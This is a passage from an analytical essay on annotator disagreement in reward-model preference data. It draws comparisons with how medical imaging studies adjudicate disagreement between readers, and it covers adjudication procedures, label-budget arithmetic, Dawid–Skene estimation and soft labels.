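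With so few pairs, the gap between "much" and "slightly" could be chance. Some of the changes were probably moves to "about the same" rather than reversals. Still, the participants were judging answers to their own questions, and they agreed with themselves about as often as AlpacaFarm's annotators agreed with one another (66%). The tasks differ, but the comparison shows why developers shouldn't treat all disagreement between annotators as a difference in values.

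Three days is short by imaging standards. The FDA says even four weeks may not be enough, and it expects data from manufacturers that want a different gap between readings. Annotators who remember their first answer will tend to repeat it, so the true stability of these judgments may be lower than 68%.

In the six-week contracts that Lambert describes, annotators could judge some pairs from the first two weeks again in the last two. Repeating 100 pairs out of 2,000 would add only 5% to the work and would measure self-agreement to within about nine percentage points.

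Developers could also time the repeats to test for fatigue and stress. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* suggests that strain from reviewing disturbing material may carry over into later preference work and change which answers annotators reward. If colleagues work under the same conditions, their labels could shift together. This is a hypothesis, with a plan for testing it but no data yet. A developer could look for the effect by placing the same pairs early in some shifts and late in others.

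### Error or ambivalence

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable judgments in two public datasets. In one, PRISM, people scored chatbot responses, and some scored exactly the same exchange more than once. The researchers examined 44 cases in which the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100, and classed 25 as "non-attitudes", where the person had no real opinion to report. One annotator scored the same routine chatbot reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.

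The researchers classed another 14 cases as constructed preferences, views the person formed on the spot from whatever came to mind. In one case, a chatbot gave a neutral answer when asked whether Kanye is a good role model, and an annotator scored that answer at 87 and later at 54. The answer could seem balanced on one day and evasive on another. Four of the remaining cases looked like mistakes in doing the task, and one looked like a real but unsettled opinion. These proportions describe only the inconsistent cases, and they depend on the researchers' view of which exchanges could give someone a reason to hold an opinion.

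In PluriHarms, people rate how harmful a prompt is. Ghafouri and colleagues compared ratings of differently worded prompts with the same meaning, and 16.7% of these differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to another request for essentially the same thing. This comparison used only seven pairs of prompts, so the result may not hold for harmful requests in general.

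More consistent annotators rated prompts as 13 points more harmful on average. Removing the highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

Removing annotators at random also flips close votes, so the changes alone don't show that filtering corrected those verdicts. If five annotators split three to two, dropping two at random reverses the majority 30% of the time. The 18.6% needs to be compared with a random baseline of this kind.

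The link between consistency and severity may also be partly an artifact of the rating scale. An annotator who rates every prompt above 90 can never give the same prompt two ratings 15 points apart, even if they pay little attention. A consistency filter would keep that person and might drop a thoughtful annotator who uses the whole scale. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves reward models. Until someone tests this, the flipped verdicts show that the choice of annotators matters but don't show that the remaining annotators are right.

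Repeat readings alone cannot separate error from ambivalence, just as agreement between two annotators cannot separate error from differing values. An annotator who firmly prefers A but misclicks 20% of the time will give the same answer on both readings 68% of the time, and so will one who is torn and chooses A on 80% of days.

When an annotator answers the same item differently on a repeat reading, a developer could show them both answers and ask them to explain the change. This might help distinguish mistakes from real ambivalence, since someone who misread a response will usually withdraw one answer, while someone who is torn may stand by both. Imaging panels already revisit cases on which readers differ, and this would extend the idea to differences between one annotator's own answers. The explanations may be unreliable, though, because people are good at inventing reasons for choices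 they barely remember making.

What to do with an unstable label depends on why it is unstable. Errors should be removed, and if a question has no real preference behind it, asking more people won't create one. An ambivalent judgment can be worth keeping as a weak preference, as Ghafouri and colleagues accept for constructed preferences. Deleting every unstable pair would leave a dataset of easy choices, and a reward model tested only on those would look better than it is. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports 72.8% accuracy, but only on clear preferences (the "much better" pairs), so the figure probably overstates its model's accuracy on close ones.

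### Radiologists who compare instead of rate

Imaging researchers have also borrowed from language-model data collection. *Improving Annotation Quality and Overcoming Data Scarcity in ML-Based Medical Image Analysis* (Bergström, 2025) reports a study in which six radiologists assessed thickening of the airway walls in 75 CT images. When they rated each image as none, mild, moderate or severe, their agreement was about 0.4 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Some rated no images severe, while others gave that rating to about a fifth of them.

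The radiologists also compared the images two at a time and said which showed more thickening. TrueSkill, a program designed to match players in online games, used the comparisons to score each image and to select the next pair from images whose ranks were still uncertain. Agreement rose to about 0.6.

Comparing images removes one common source of disagreement. Two radiologists may see the same difference between two images but draw the line for "severe" in different places. However, the researchers converted the rankings back to the four categories using the average distribution of ratings, which gave every radiologist the same share of severe cases. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the conversion, and rescaling the original ratings might have achieved part of it. The study also measured agreement but had no biopsy or later outcome to show whose ranking was right.

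The main drawback is the number of comparisons. Seventy-five images make 2,775 possible pairs, and although TrueSkill needs only some of them, rating each image once is much quicker. A hybrid method, in which radiologists rated the images first and then refined the order by comparing them, reached the same agreement with fewer comparisons. Bergström later developed a way to choose comparisons using features of the images, but has not yet tried it in a large clinical study.

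A comparison, like a "chosen" label, is only relative. It can show that one patient's airways are thicker than another's but not whether either patient is ill, so someone would still have to decide where on the ranking a clinic should begin treatment.

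## Settling disagreement between several readers

Well-trained readers with clear instructions still disagree on some cases. Imaging researchers settle these disagreements by a procedure chosen in advance, and that choice can change both the reference standard and the measured performance of a device. Developers of language models more often record one annotator's vote or discard disputed pairs.

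### Four procedures for one photograph

Suppose three eye specialists independently grade a photograph of a retina for diabetic retinopathy. Two see no disease, but the third notices a small haemorrhage and grades the case as moderate.

Majority of three records an eye as healthy if at least two of the three readers grade it healthy. This rule needs no meeting or senior reader, but it gives no answer when all three grades differ. *Performance of a Support Vector Machine Learning Tool for Diagnosing Diabetic Retinopathy* had three ophthalmologists grade 1,001 eyes on a five-point scale and discarded any eye that received three different grades.

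When a third reader is called in only if the first two disagree, the result depends on who reads first. If the two specialists who saw nothing read first, they agree and no third reader is called. If one of them is paired with the specialist who saw the haemorrhage, a third reader, often a senior one, decides. The researchers must define in advance what counts as a disagreement. In *Comparison of Standard 7-Field, Clarus, and Optos Ultrawidefield Imaging Systems*, a difference of one step on a 12-step severity scale was enough to call in a senior grader.

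In discussion to consensus, the specialists grade alone and then talk about the cases they disagree on. The dissenter can point to the haemorrhage, and the other two may change their minds.

The best-known form of anonymous written review is the Delphi method, which Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018) describe in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*. Experts give their answers and reasons in a questionnaire, a facilitator circulates a summary, and the experts reconsider. They repeat this until they all agree or reach a fixed number of rounds. The experts don't know who made which argument, so seniority carries less weight.

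Four radiologists read each scan in LIDC-IDRI, a public collection of 1,018 chest CT scans. Each read the scan alone, then saw the other three's marks without names and gave a final opinion. They did not have to agree. In their 2011 description of the collection, Armato and colleagues counted 2,669 lesions that at least one radiologist had marked as a nodule of 3 mm or more. All four gave that label to only 928 of them. A program that found exactly those 928 would have a sensitivity of 100% if the reference standard required four marks, and 35% if it required one.

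Majority of three and two plus one are both common in FDA submissions. Shrestha, a partner at the consultancy Innolitics, lists 20 submissions that used majority of three and ten that used two plus one. Shrestha recommends two plus one to companies on a tight budget but warns that the FDA might want a stronger method.

### Two graders and a senior adjudicator in Liberia

Sam, Rizwan and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera*, tested a smartphone-based retinal camera with built-in AI at a hospital in Monrovia. Two optometrists graded the photographs without seeing each other's grades, the AI's output or the patient's history. A senior retina specialist settled their disagreements and reviewed the cases of retinopathy the optometrists had identified, but did not grade every participant.

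The optometrists gave the same grade to 118 of the 120 images used to measure agreement, for a kappa of 0.84. At that rate, only about one image in 60 would have gone to the specialist as a dispute.

In the final reference standard, 11 of 1,198 people had disease serious enough to refer. The AI found ten of them, a sensitivity of 91% with a confidence interval from 59% to 100%. With so few cases, a single mistake in the reference standard could substantially change the estimate. If the optometrists and the AI had all missed two more cases, the true sensitivity would be 10 out of 13, or 77%, and the adjudication procedure would not have revealed the missed cases.

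The AI also flagged four people whom the reference standard classed as healthy. Having the specialist look again at only those four would unfairly favor the AI, because the second look could turn false alarms into successes but could not uncover a case the AI had missed.

Sam and colleagues had some outside evidence. Of 739 people referred to an eye clinic, 218 attended and had a full examination with dilated pupils. Doctors found referable disease in ten of them. The graders had already identified nine, and nobody could grade the tenth person's photograph. This is reassuring about the people who attended, but it is weak evidence about those whom the graders judged healthy and nobody referred.

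### How adjudication changed the scores

*Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) compares these procedures in the most detail. Three retina specialists independently graded 1,813 usable photographs, then discussed every image on which they differed until they reached consensus. Three ophthalmologists who took no part in the discussions also graded the same photographs.

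| Grades compared with the adjudicated standard | Moderate or worse cases found |
|---|---|
| Individual ophthalmologists | 75–76% |
| Majority of three ophthalmologists | 84% |
| Individual retina specialists | 74–82% |
| Majority of three retina specialists | 88% |

Krause and colleagues scored the retina specialists against a standard the specialists had helped set, which gave them an advantage. Even so, the specialists' majority vote missed 12% of the moderate or worse cases.

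Discussion changed 113 of the majority grades, making 97 more severe and 16 less severe, even though more than 80% of the eyes were healthy and a mistake on a healthy eye can only overstate disease. The specialists' errors therefore mostly understated disease, which is why voting did not remove them. In 22 images, the majority saw no disease but the panel settled on a moderate grade. The panel discussed only disputed images, so at least one specialist must have noticed something the others missed, as in the haemorrhage example.

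A retina specialist also reviewed the 193 cases on which the ophthalmologists' majority differed from the panel. The most common cause, at 36%, was a missed microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel. Another 20% came from artifacts such as dust on the lens. The same speck can appear in many photographs, so a grader who mistakes it for disease will repeat the error.

Krause and colleagues then scored three versions of a grading program against both the majority vote and the adjudicated standard. They used the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the program gives a randomly chosen image with moderate or worse disease a higher score than a randomly chosen image with milder or no disease.

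| Reference standard | Original program | Original program, sharper images | Final program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three | 0.952 | 0.978 | 0.986 |
| Adjudicated | 0.942 | 0.960 | 0.986 |

The same predictions from the program with sharper images fell short of a perfect AUC by 0.022 under one standard and 0.040 under the other. The choice of standard mattered even more for detecting mild disease. Sharper images raised the AUC from 0.952 to 0.984 when the adjudicated grades were the standard, but seemed to add only about one percentage point when the majority vote was. A team with only the majority vote might have decided that sharper images weren't worth the extra computation.

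This is direct evidence for adjudicating an evaluation set, but the evidence that adjudication improves training is weaker. Krause and colleagues say that adjudicating a small set of images allowed them to improve the program substantially. They used 3,737 adjudicated images to choose settings such as image resolution, but trained the program on about 1.7 million unadjudicated images. They also enlarged the training set and changed the program's architecture, so the improvement can't be attributed to adjudication alone. They leave the effect of adjudicating training labels to future work.

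By analogy, a language-model developer could adjudicate a few thousand preference pairs and use them to choose between reward models or training settings. That would cost far less than adjudicating the whole training set.

### Does discussion find the right answer?

Meetings of senior specialists are expensive, so *Remote Tool-based Adjudication for Grading Diabetic Retinopathy* (Ali, Basham and colleagues, 2019) tested whether panels could settle disagreements online. Five panels of three retina specialists graded the same 499 images. One panel settled its disagreements in person, and the other four used a remote system in which members took turns reviewing each disputed image until they agreed.

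The remote panels' grades closely matched those of the in-person panel, with weighted kappas from 0.92 to 0.96. These kappas penalise large differences much more than small ones, and they measure whether panels agree with each other, not whether they are right. Still, a developer who wants adjudication doesn't have to get everyone into the same room. Two of the remote panels used a rubric that broke the grade down into visible features, and they reached consensus in fewer rounds.

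A procedure can also look more reproducible than it is if it leaves some cases ungraded. In *Evaluation of Diabetic Retinopathy Using the ETDRS Severity Scale*, Domalpally, Trane and colleagues (2018) had experienced readers grade 129 eyes by single reader, by two readers with an adjudicator, and by majority vote, then repeat each method. All three methods had weighted kappas above 0.8, and majority vote had the highest. But majority vote left 11% of eyes ungradable, compared with 1.5% for each of the other methods. If those eyes were harder to grade, excluding them would have raised its kappa. Domalpally and colleagues preferred two readers with an adjudicator.

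A common worry about discussion is that one confident person will sway the rest, so Shrestha advises against having experts label every case together. The advice comes from experience with submissions, but the experimental evidence is less clear.

Schaekermann and colleagues recruited 316 crowdworkers for two tasks: deciding whether a product review was sarcastic, and deciding whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a particular place. The workers answered alone, then joined groups of two or three that included at least one dissenter. They argued under pseudonyms in a text chat and answered again in private, with "irresolvable" as an extra option.

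Discussion made workers more accurate on the sentences with known answers. Workers who reconsidered alone did not improve, nor did those who saw that others disagreed but could not discuss it. These comparison groups had only 24 and 26 people, so a small benefit could have gone unnoticed. The result suggests that hearing other people's reasons helps more than learning only that they disagree.

Groups in which one person wrote far more than the others were more likely to agree and, when there was a known answer, to get it right. Perhaps the person with the best evidence had the most to explain. Schaekermann and colleagues also concluded that their procedure discouraged groupthink, because groups split two to one ended with the majority's answer only about half the time. This is weak evidence, because the other half includes groups that never agreed, and they did not compare their procedure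 with one that put more pressure on dissenters. Workers also had a reason to go along with the others, since they were offered a bonus if the whole group gave the correct answer.

### What happens to disputed preference pairs

When a training set has only one label per pair, developers cannot see where annotators would disagree. Developers who collect several labels can take a majority vote, average the ratings or discard the pairs on which annotators differ.

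In *Omni-Reward*, Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2025) discarded disputed pairs when they built a benchmark for reward models that judge text, images, video and audio. Three annotators labelled every pair against a written criterion. The researchers first dropped 23% of the items because the criterion was invalid, then 15% because the annotators' preferences conflicted, leaving 3,725 pairs for testing. They did not apply this procedure to their training data, which came mostly from existing datasets.

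A conflict rate of 15% is low. If any split vote counted as a conflict and every conflict came from a random error, each annotator would have erred on about 5% of pairs. The corresponding estimate for AlpacaFarm's annotators was 22%. The written criteria probably helped, and the three annotators, all doctoral students in computer science, may agree with one another more than members of the public would.

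Discarding disputed pairs inflates scores, just as deleting unstable ones does. Suppose a model is right on 90% of clear pairs and on 60% of disputed pairs that have a right answer. If these disputed pairs make up 15% of the total, the model's accuracy is 85.5%, but it will score 90% on a benchmark that excludes them.

Combining labels can also create a mismatch between training and test data. Kitamura, Prevedello and Colak (2024), in *Lessons Learned in Building Expertly Annotated Multi-Institution Datasets*, explain that the radiology society RSNA accepts some errors in the training labels for its AI competitions but assigns at least three annotators to each test case. In a competition to find pneumonia on chest X-rays, the organisers defined the correct area in the test images as the overlap of the annotators' boxes. This made the test boxes consistently smaller than the training boxes,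 which single annotators had drawn. To get the best scores, competitors had to notice the difference and adjust for it.

Averaging worked better in a competition to estimate children's ages from X-rays of their hands. The organisers averaged the estimates of six radiologists, and the winning program's estimates were closer to that average than to any one radiologist's estimates. Kitamura and colleagues take this as a sign that the average was more accurate. That is probably true, although averaging would not have removed an overestimate shared by all six.

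### A budget of 30,000 readings

Suppose a developer can pay for 30,000 readings by annotators who each choose the wrong response 25% of the time. It could collect one label for each of 30,000 pairs, or several labels per pair for fewer pairs. To compare these options, we can estimate how many error-free labels would be equally useful for training. This is roughly N(1 − 2e)², where N is the number of pairs and e is the error rate of their final labels.

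A majority of three is wrong when at least two annotators are wrong:

3e²(1 − e) + e³ = 0.156

With two plus one, the first two annotators differ on 2e(1 − e), or 37.5%, of pairs, so a pair takes 2.375 readings on average. The budget therefore covers about 12,630 pairs. The error rate is the same as for majority of three, because a third vote cannot change the result when the first two agree.

An expert adjudicator who errs 10% of the time does better, leaving 10% of final labels wrong. Both annotators are wrong on 6.25% of pairs, and on another 3.75% they disagree and the adjudicator chooses the wrong label.

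| How the developer spends the budget | Pairs with a final label | Final error rate | Training information |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label per pair | 30,000 | 25% | 7,500 |
| Majority of three | 10,000 | 15.6% | 4,730 |
| Two annotators, plus a third if they differ | 12,630 | 15.6% | 5,970 |
| Two annotators, disputed pairs discarded | 9,375 | 10% | 6,000 |
| Two annotators plus an expert at the same price | 12,630 | 10% | 8,080 |
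| Two annotators plus an expert at five times the price | 7,740 | 10% | 4,950 |

For the same money, single labels beat a majority vote of three at every error rate, because the vote triples the cost of a pair but makes its label at most 2.25 times as informative. Two plus one also loses to single labels at every error rate, though by less. At an error rate of 25%, it is no better than discarding the disputed pairs and spending the money on new ones.

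The 8,080 for an equally priced expert doesn't justify adjudication, because at that price the developer should have experts label all 30,000 pairs, which would be worth 19,200. If experts cost five times as much as other annotators, the budget buys 6,000 expert labels worth 3,840, and ordinary single labels are the best choice. Adjudication beats ordinary single labels only if an expert reading costs less than about 1.5 times as much as an ordinary one, and at that price it would be better to use experts for everything.

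These calculations assume that errors are independent, equally likely on every pair and equally harmful. They also leave out the effort of obtaining new pairs. That effort is small for a developer whose model can write another two responses in seconds, but a hospital can't produce another patient with a rare cancer. With only 10,000 pairs available, single labels would be worth 2,500 and a majority of three 4,730, so extra readings make more sense when cases are scarce.

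The choice may not matter much for training. Cutting the clean labels from 7,500 to 4,730 would reduce the largest achievable gain by less than 3%, according to the √log M rule that Aouad and colleagues found.

### Why evaluation sets are different

If the developer only wants to know which of two reward models is better, and the label errors are random, the same formula applies to an evaluation set. Collecting single labels on more pairs would again be the most efficient way to spend the labeling budget. Adjudication becomes worthwhile when the developer also needs to know how good a model is.

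If 25% of the evaluation labels are wrong, a reward model that is right on 90% of pairs has an expected score of 70%, however many labels the developer collects. Using the majority label from three annotators raises the expected score to 77.5%, and having the expert adjudicator settle disagreements between two annotators raises it to 82%. The earlier correction for random label errors can't replace these methods, because the reward model may share the annotators' mistakes.

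Evaluation sets are also small. Even at five times the ordinary price per reading, adjudicating 2,000 pairs would cost as much as 7,750 ordinary readings. That is less than 4% of the cost of a training set with 200,000 single labels, and the developer can use the adjudicated pairs to test every later reward model.

Discussion and expert review can also bring in evidence that the first annotators lacked, and so correct some shared mistakes that voting would preserve. This benefit is harder to put into a formula. The lopsided corrections that Krause and colleagues found are an example from imaging. No comparable experiment on preference evaluation sets appears to exist, so applying the finding to reward models is an analogy.

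### Mistakes that never reach the adjudicator

The budget calculation assumed that annotators err independently. Suppose each annotator still errs on 25% of pairs, but on 15% of all pairs they share a misconception and make the same mistake. On the remaining pairs, they err independently.

| | All errors independent | Some errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate of one annotator | 25% | 25% |
| Agreement between two annotators | 62.5% | 82% |
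| Error rate of majority of three | 15.6% | 18% |
| Error rate of two annotators plus the expert | 10% | 18% |

The expert's advantage has almost disappeared because the expert sees only the disputed pairs, and annotators who share a misconception agree on the pairs it affects. Adding more annotators can't push the majority's error rate below 15%.

Meanwhile, the data look better. A developer who saw 82% agreement and assumed independent errors would estimate an error rate of about 10%, when the true rate is 25%. The developer might then decide to stop using an adjudicator.

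A simple remedy is to send the adjudicator a random sample of the pairs the annotators agreed on. In this example, about one in five agreed labels is wrong, so an expert who did not share the misconception would find roughly 40 errors in a sample of 200. For a similar check in Liberia, the senior specialist could have graded a random sample of the people both optometrists considered healthy. Because few people there had referable disease, the sample would have had to be large to find any missed cases.

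The adjudicator also needs information or training that the annotators lacked, or they may share the misconception.

### What an adjudicator can settle

Some preference disputes resemble the overlooked haemorrhage, while others have no answer for an adjudicator to find.

| Why annotators differ | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| One missed a fact | Only one noticed that a function crashes on an empty list | Run the code and correct the label |
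| One misread the instructions | The prompt asks for two or three sentences, and one annotator ignored the limit | Explain the rule and check similar pairs |
| The prompt lacks context | A user asks whether a dose is safe but gives no age or weight | Add the missing details and label the pair again |
| They want different things | One likes chatty advice about descaling a kettle, the other likes it plain | Record the split |

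Krause and colleagues found that some specialists on their panel had misread an instruction. When judging swelling of the macula, the central part of the retina, these specialists counted fatty deposits within two disc diameters as grounds for referral, but the study's protocol set the limit at one. The panel noticed this during adjudication and reassessed every image that might have been affected, including any its members had agreed on. A language-model developer should do the same when a dispute exposes an unclear instruction, because annotators may have agreed on other items by making the same mistake.

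The reason for a disagreement also helps predict whether discussion will resolve it. In Schaekermann and colleagues' experiment, groups were less likely to reach agreement when members blamed personal taste, vague definitions or contradictory evidence. Using a statistical model, they estimated that if every member blamed taste, the odds of agreement were about 12% of what they were if nobody did. That would reduce a 50% chance of agreement to about 10%.

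Groups that reached agreement were more likely to be right when they had attributed their disagreement to missing context, and less likely when they thought the case needed more expertise. The second result is a reason to have a pharmacist decide questions about drug interactions, even though lay annotators may well reach a consensus through discussion.

Chen and Zhang (2023) designed a process that separates two of these causes. Their annotation tool measures ambiguity and disagreement separately for each item. Ambiguous items get more context, while annotators discuss the items they disagree on and use the result to write new guidelines. For preference pairs, new guidelines would help only if annotators disagreed about the developer's own rules rather than about what the public likes.

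A majority vote can also hide differences in taste. If 70% of people prefer response A, a majority of three randomly chosen people will prefer it 78% of the time. A reward model trained on majority labels would learn a score gap of 1.29 between the two responses, when the true preferences imply 0.85. Majority votes on matters of taste therefore widen score gaps, which random errors would shrink. Discussion could make this worse, because three people who agree on A only after arguing produce the same label as three who chose it immediately.

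Adjudicators therefore need an "irresolvable" option like the one Schaekermann and colleagues gave their workers. Each annotator could write a sentence explaining their choice before the adjudicator sees a disputed pair. If one annotator missed a bug, the adjudicator can correct the label. If both understood the responses but prefer different things, the adjudicator should leave both votes in the file.

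## Estimating label error and keeping real disagreement

A developer who keeps every vote still has to decide how far to trust each annotator. Statisticians can estimate annotators' error rates from the votes alone, without knowing the right answers. The standard method comes from medicine, where Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, used it to measure observers' mistakes in patient records when the patient's true response was unavailable. Their method suits questions of fact, but on questions of taste it can assign high error rates to annotators who sincerely hold a minority view.

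### One round of Dawid–Skene

Suppose three annotators check ten functions for bugs.

| Number of functions | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | bug | bug | fine | bug |
| 3 | bug | fine | bug | bug |
| 3 | fine | fine | fine | fine |
| 1 | bug | fine | fine | fine |

The method first treats the majority answer as correct, which gives six functions with bugs and four without. It then estimates each annotator's error rates separately for functions with bugs and functions without. Annotator 1 caught all six bugs but wrongly flagged one of the four functions without bugs. Annotators 2 and 3 each caught three of the six bugs and raised no false alarms.

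The next step is to recalculate the probability that each function has a bug. For the function in the last row, we multiply the share of functions of each kind by the chance that each annotator would vote as they did:

bug: 0.6 × 1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15

no bug: 0.4 × 0.25 × 1 × 1 = 0.10

The probability of a bug is therefore 0.15/(0.15 + 0.10), or 60%, even though two of the three annotators passed the function. Their votes carry little weight because each misses half of all bugs. The other nine labels stay the same.

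In the second round, the last function counts as 60% of a buggy function and 40% of a sound one. Annotator 1's supposed false alarm now looks less like a mistake, so the probability of a bug rises to 83%. A third round raises it to 93%, and the rounds continue until the estimates barely change. Toloka's documentation page *DawidSkene* calls the two alternating steps the E-step (estimate the labels) and the M-step (estimate the error rates).

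Ten functions are far too few to justify such confidence. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, by Passonneau and Carpenter, adds a small fraction to the counts so that sparse data are less likely to produce error rates of exactly zero. Passonneau and Carpenter applied the method to the meanings of 45 words in context, with up to 25 crowdworkers labelling each sentence. This cost less than half as much as conventional labelling by trained annotators, and every label came with a probability. The method can also learn from bad annotators if their errors are predictable, because someone who always gives the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question is as informative as someone who is always right.

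### When a minority looks like a bad annotator

Those probabilities depend on the assumptions that each item has one true answer and that annotators make mistakes independently. The basic method also gives an annotator the same error rates on easy and hard items. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) criticises this and adds a measure of each item's difficulty. If most annotators miss the same subtle bug, Dawid–Skene can raise the probability of the wrong answer and lower the score of the one person who caught the bug.

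The first assumption fails on matters of taste. Suppose five people judge whether 100 jokes are offensive. Four come from one community and the fifth from another, and the two communities disagree about 30 of the jokes. Everyone answers sincerely and consistently. Dawid–Skene will score the first four people as perfect and the fifth as wrong on 30 jokes. More rounds won't change this, because the method can't distinguish people who always agree from people who are always right. A developer who removes anyone with an error rate above 25% will remove the fifth person.

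*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) measured this effect in simulations with 150 annotators, a fifth of them from a minority group. As the groups disagreed on more items, Dawid–Skene and four other methods, including majority vote, still recovered the majority's views accurately but became steadily worse at recovering the minority's.

Their own method lets each group have its own true answer to every item, and counts a vote as noise only if it differs from the answer of the annotator's group. Its estimates of annotators' competence correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, a similar method that assumes a single truth. It was still less accurate about the minority than about the majority. Each item had only five votes, so about a third of items would have had none from the minority.

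The simulation favoured the new method because the simulated annotators followed the rules the method assumes. Members of real groups also disagree with each other. The developer has to know which groups matter and which annotators belong to them, and dividing annotators badly could make ordinary mistakes look like group views.

### Scoring a skin classifier against uncertain answers

Imaging researchers face a milder version of the problem when experts disagree about a fact and nobody can check who is right. They can account for the variation in the experts' answers when they score the device, instead of choosing one answer as the truth.

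Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, did this for programs that identify 419 skin conditions from photographs. Several dermatologists had ranked the likely conditions for each case. Earlier work gave a condition one point each time a dermatologist ranked it first, half a point for second and a third of a point for third, then treated the condition with the most points as the truth.

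In one case, five of six dermatologists listed melanoma somewhere in their rankings, but haemangioma, a benign growth of blood vessels, ranked highest overall. Two programs each offered three possible diagnoses that included haemangioma, so both would have received full credit under the old rule, even though one had left out melanoma.

Stutz and colleagues replaced the single answer with 1,000 random sets of probabilities for the conditions, all consistent with the dermatologists' rankings. They took the most likely condition in each set as the answer and scored the programs against it. The program that omitted melanoma was right in 70% of the sets under one statistical model and 52% under another, while the program that included it was right in at least 99% under both.

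At least a quarter of cases in the dataset had substantial uncertainty about the leading condition. The share of cases in which a program's three suggestions included the answer varied by up to 4 percentage points between the best and worst draws. The old method typically overstated performance. When the researchers required the suggestions to match the dermatologists' two or three most likely conditions, accuracy fell sharply and the ranking of the programs changed.

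These figures depend on how much the researchers trusted the dermatologists, a setting they varied by hand because they could not estimate it. The method also cannot distinguish careless labelling from photographs that show too little. When two other dermatologists informally reviewed some of the most uncertain cases, they attributed most disagreements to missing information or inconclusive images and only a few to mistakes.

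Other dermatology results also suggest that some images are ambiguous. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* examined images that AI programs consistently misclassified. Dermatologists agreed with the recorded labels less on these images (kappa 0.08) than on ordinary ones (kappa 0.61). But some of the labels on the misclassified images may be wrong, since a mislabelled image would make both the programs and the dermatologists appear mistaken.

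Voted labels can also make a program's stated confidence misleading. In *Conformal Prediction Under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Stutz et al. (2023) studied programs that list possible skin conditions, adjusted so that the list contains the answer a chosen share of the time. When the researchers checked lists adjusted to contain the voted label 72% of the time against the experts' individual opinions, the lists fell short by 10% on average.

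A developer with five votes on each preference pair in an evaluation set could borrow this approach by resampling the votes many times and reporting the range of scores. It should also report clear and disputed pairs separately. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that when the right answer is very uncertain, an expert may score no better than someone labelling at random. If experts split 55 to 45 on a case, a new expert will match the majority only 55% of the time, barely better than a coin toss, so a low score on such cases is weak evidence about competence.

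### Soft labels and what they cost

A soft label keeps disagreement in the training data. *The problem with the ‘truth’* recommends soft labels for endometriosis, where scans, surgery and tissue analysis often point to different conclusions. If three radiologists read an ultrasound sign differently, the label would record how their opinions divided.

A soft label of 70% can mean two things. For endometriosis, it means one patient has an estimated 70% chance of having the disease, and better evidence should move the label towards 0 or 100%. For a joke, it may mean that 70% of people find the joke offensive, and further evidence would only make the estimate of that share more precise. The two labels look identical in a data file, so the developer needs to record which kind each is.

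Training on soft labels makes a model's uncertainty match annotator disagreement better than label smoothing does, a simpler method that adds the same amount of doubt to every majority label. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) compared the two on a dataset in which 100 people judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correlation between the model's uncertainty and the annotators' disagreement was 0.64 with soft labels and at most 0.49 with smoothing. Accuracy was about the same, at 78% and 77%.

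Ten annotators per item gave most of the improvement in matching the human percentages, but identifying the items people disagreed about took 20 to 50. Ten votes on each of 200,000 preference pairs would mean two million judgments. Kohli kept the number of items fixed while adding annotators, so the experiment doesn't show whether the money would be better spent on new items. For a large training set it probably would be, given the earlier budget calculations.

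### A hundred opinions on one conversation

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) shows how much disagreement a typical safety dataset could be missing. The researchers had 123 Americans judge the same 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. They aimed for equal numbers of raters in each combination of age and ethnic group, and later removed 19 raters for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. A second set contains 990 conversations, each with 60 to 70 ratings from raters in India and the US.

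The majority view is much more reliable with this many ratings. If 60% of a population considers a conversation safe, a majority of five randomly chosen raters will call it unsafe 32% of the time. With 104 raters, this happens about 2% of the time.

A reliable majority can still differ from the experts. A safety specialist's label, checked by a panel of five, disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34% of the conversations. The specialist said unsafe and the crowd said safe on 30% of all conversations, and the reverse happened on 4%. The specialists came from the team that writes the rating guidelines, so the labels alone can't show whether they noticed violations that the crowd missed or applied company rules that the crowd did not share.

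Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate sincere differences from noise. Their scoring rule may add some noise, because it counts a rating as unsafe if the rater answers "yes" to any of 16 safety questions. A rater who wrongly answered "yes" to each question 2% of the time, with independent errors, would rate 28% of harmless conversations as unsafe.

### Why people prefer different responses

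In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for the causes of disagreement in two preference datasets with several votes per pair. They counted opposing choices as disagreement unless every annotator was neutral or had only a slight preference. By this count, annotators disagreed on 39% of all pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers then read samples of these pairs and recorded the likely causes. A pair could have several causes, and the table leaves out three of the rarer ones.

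| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Refusing for safety reasons | 16% | 0% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences, not annotators' mistakes. Their evidence is weaker than it looks, because they inferred the causes from the responses without asking the annotators or retesting them. Two responses usually differ in length, so length can seem to explain almost any disagreement. Still, their examples make it hard to treat every minority vote as a misclick. Up to a quarter of the disputed pairs also included a response with errors, and a better-informed annotator might have settled some of those.

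### Reward models that predict a spread

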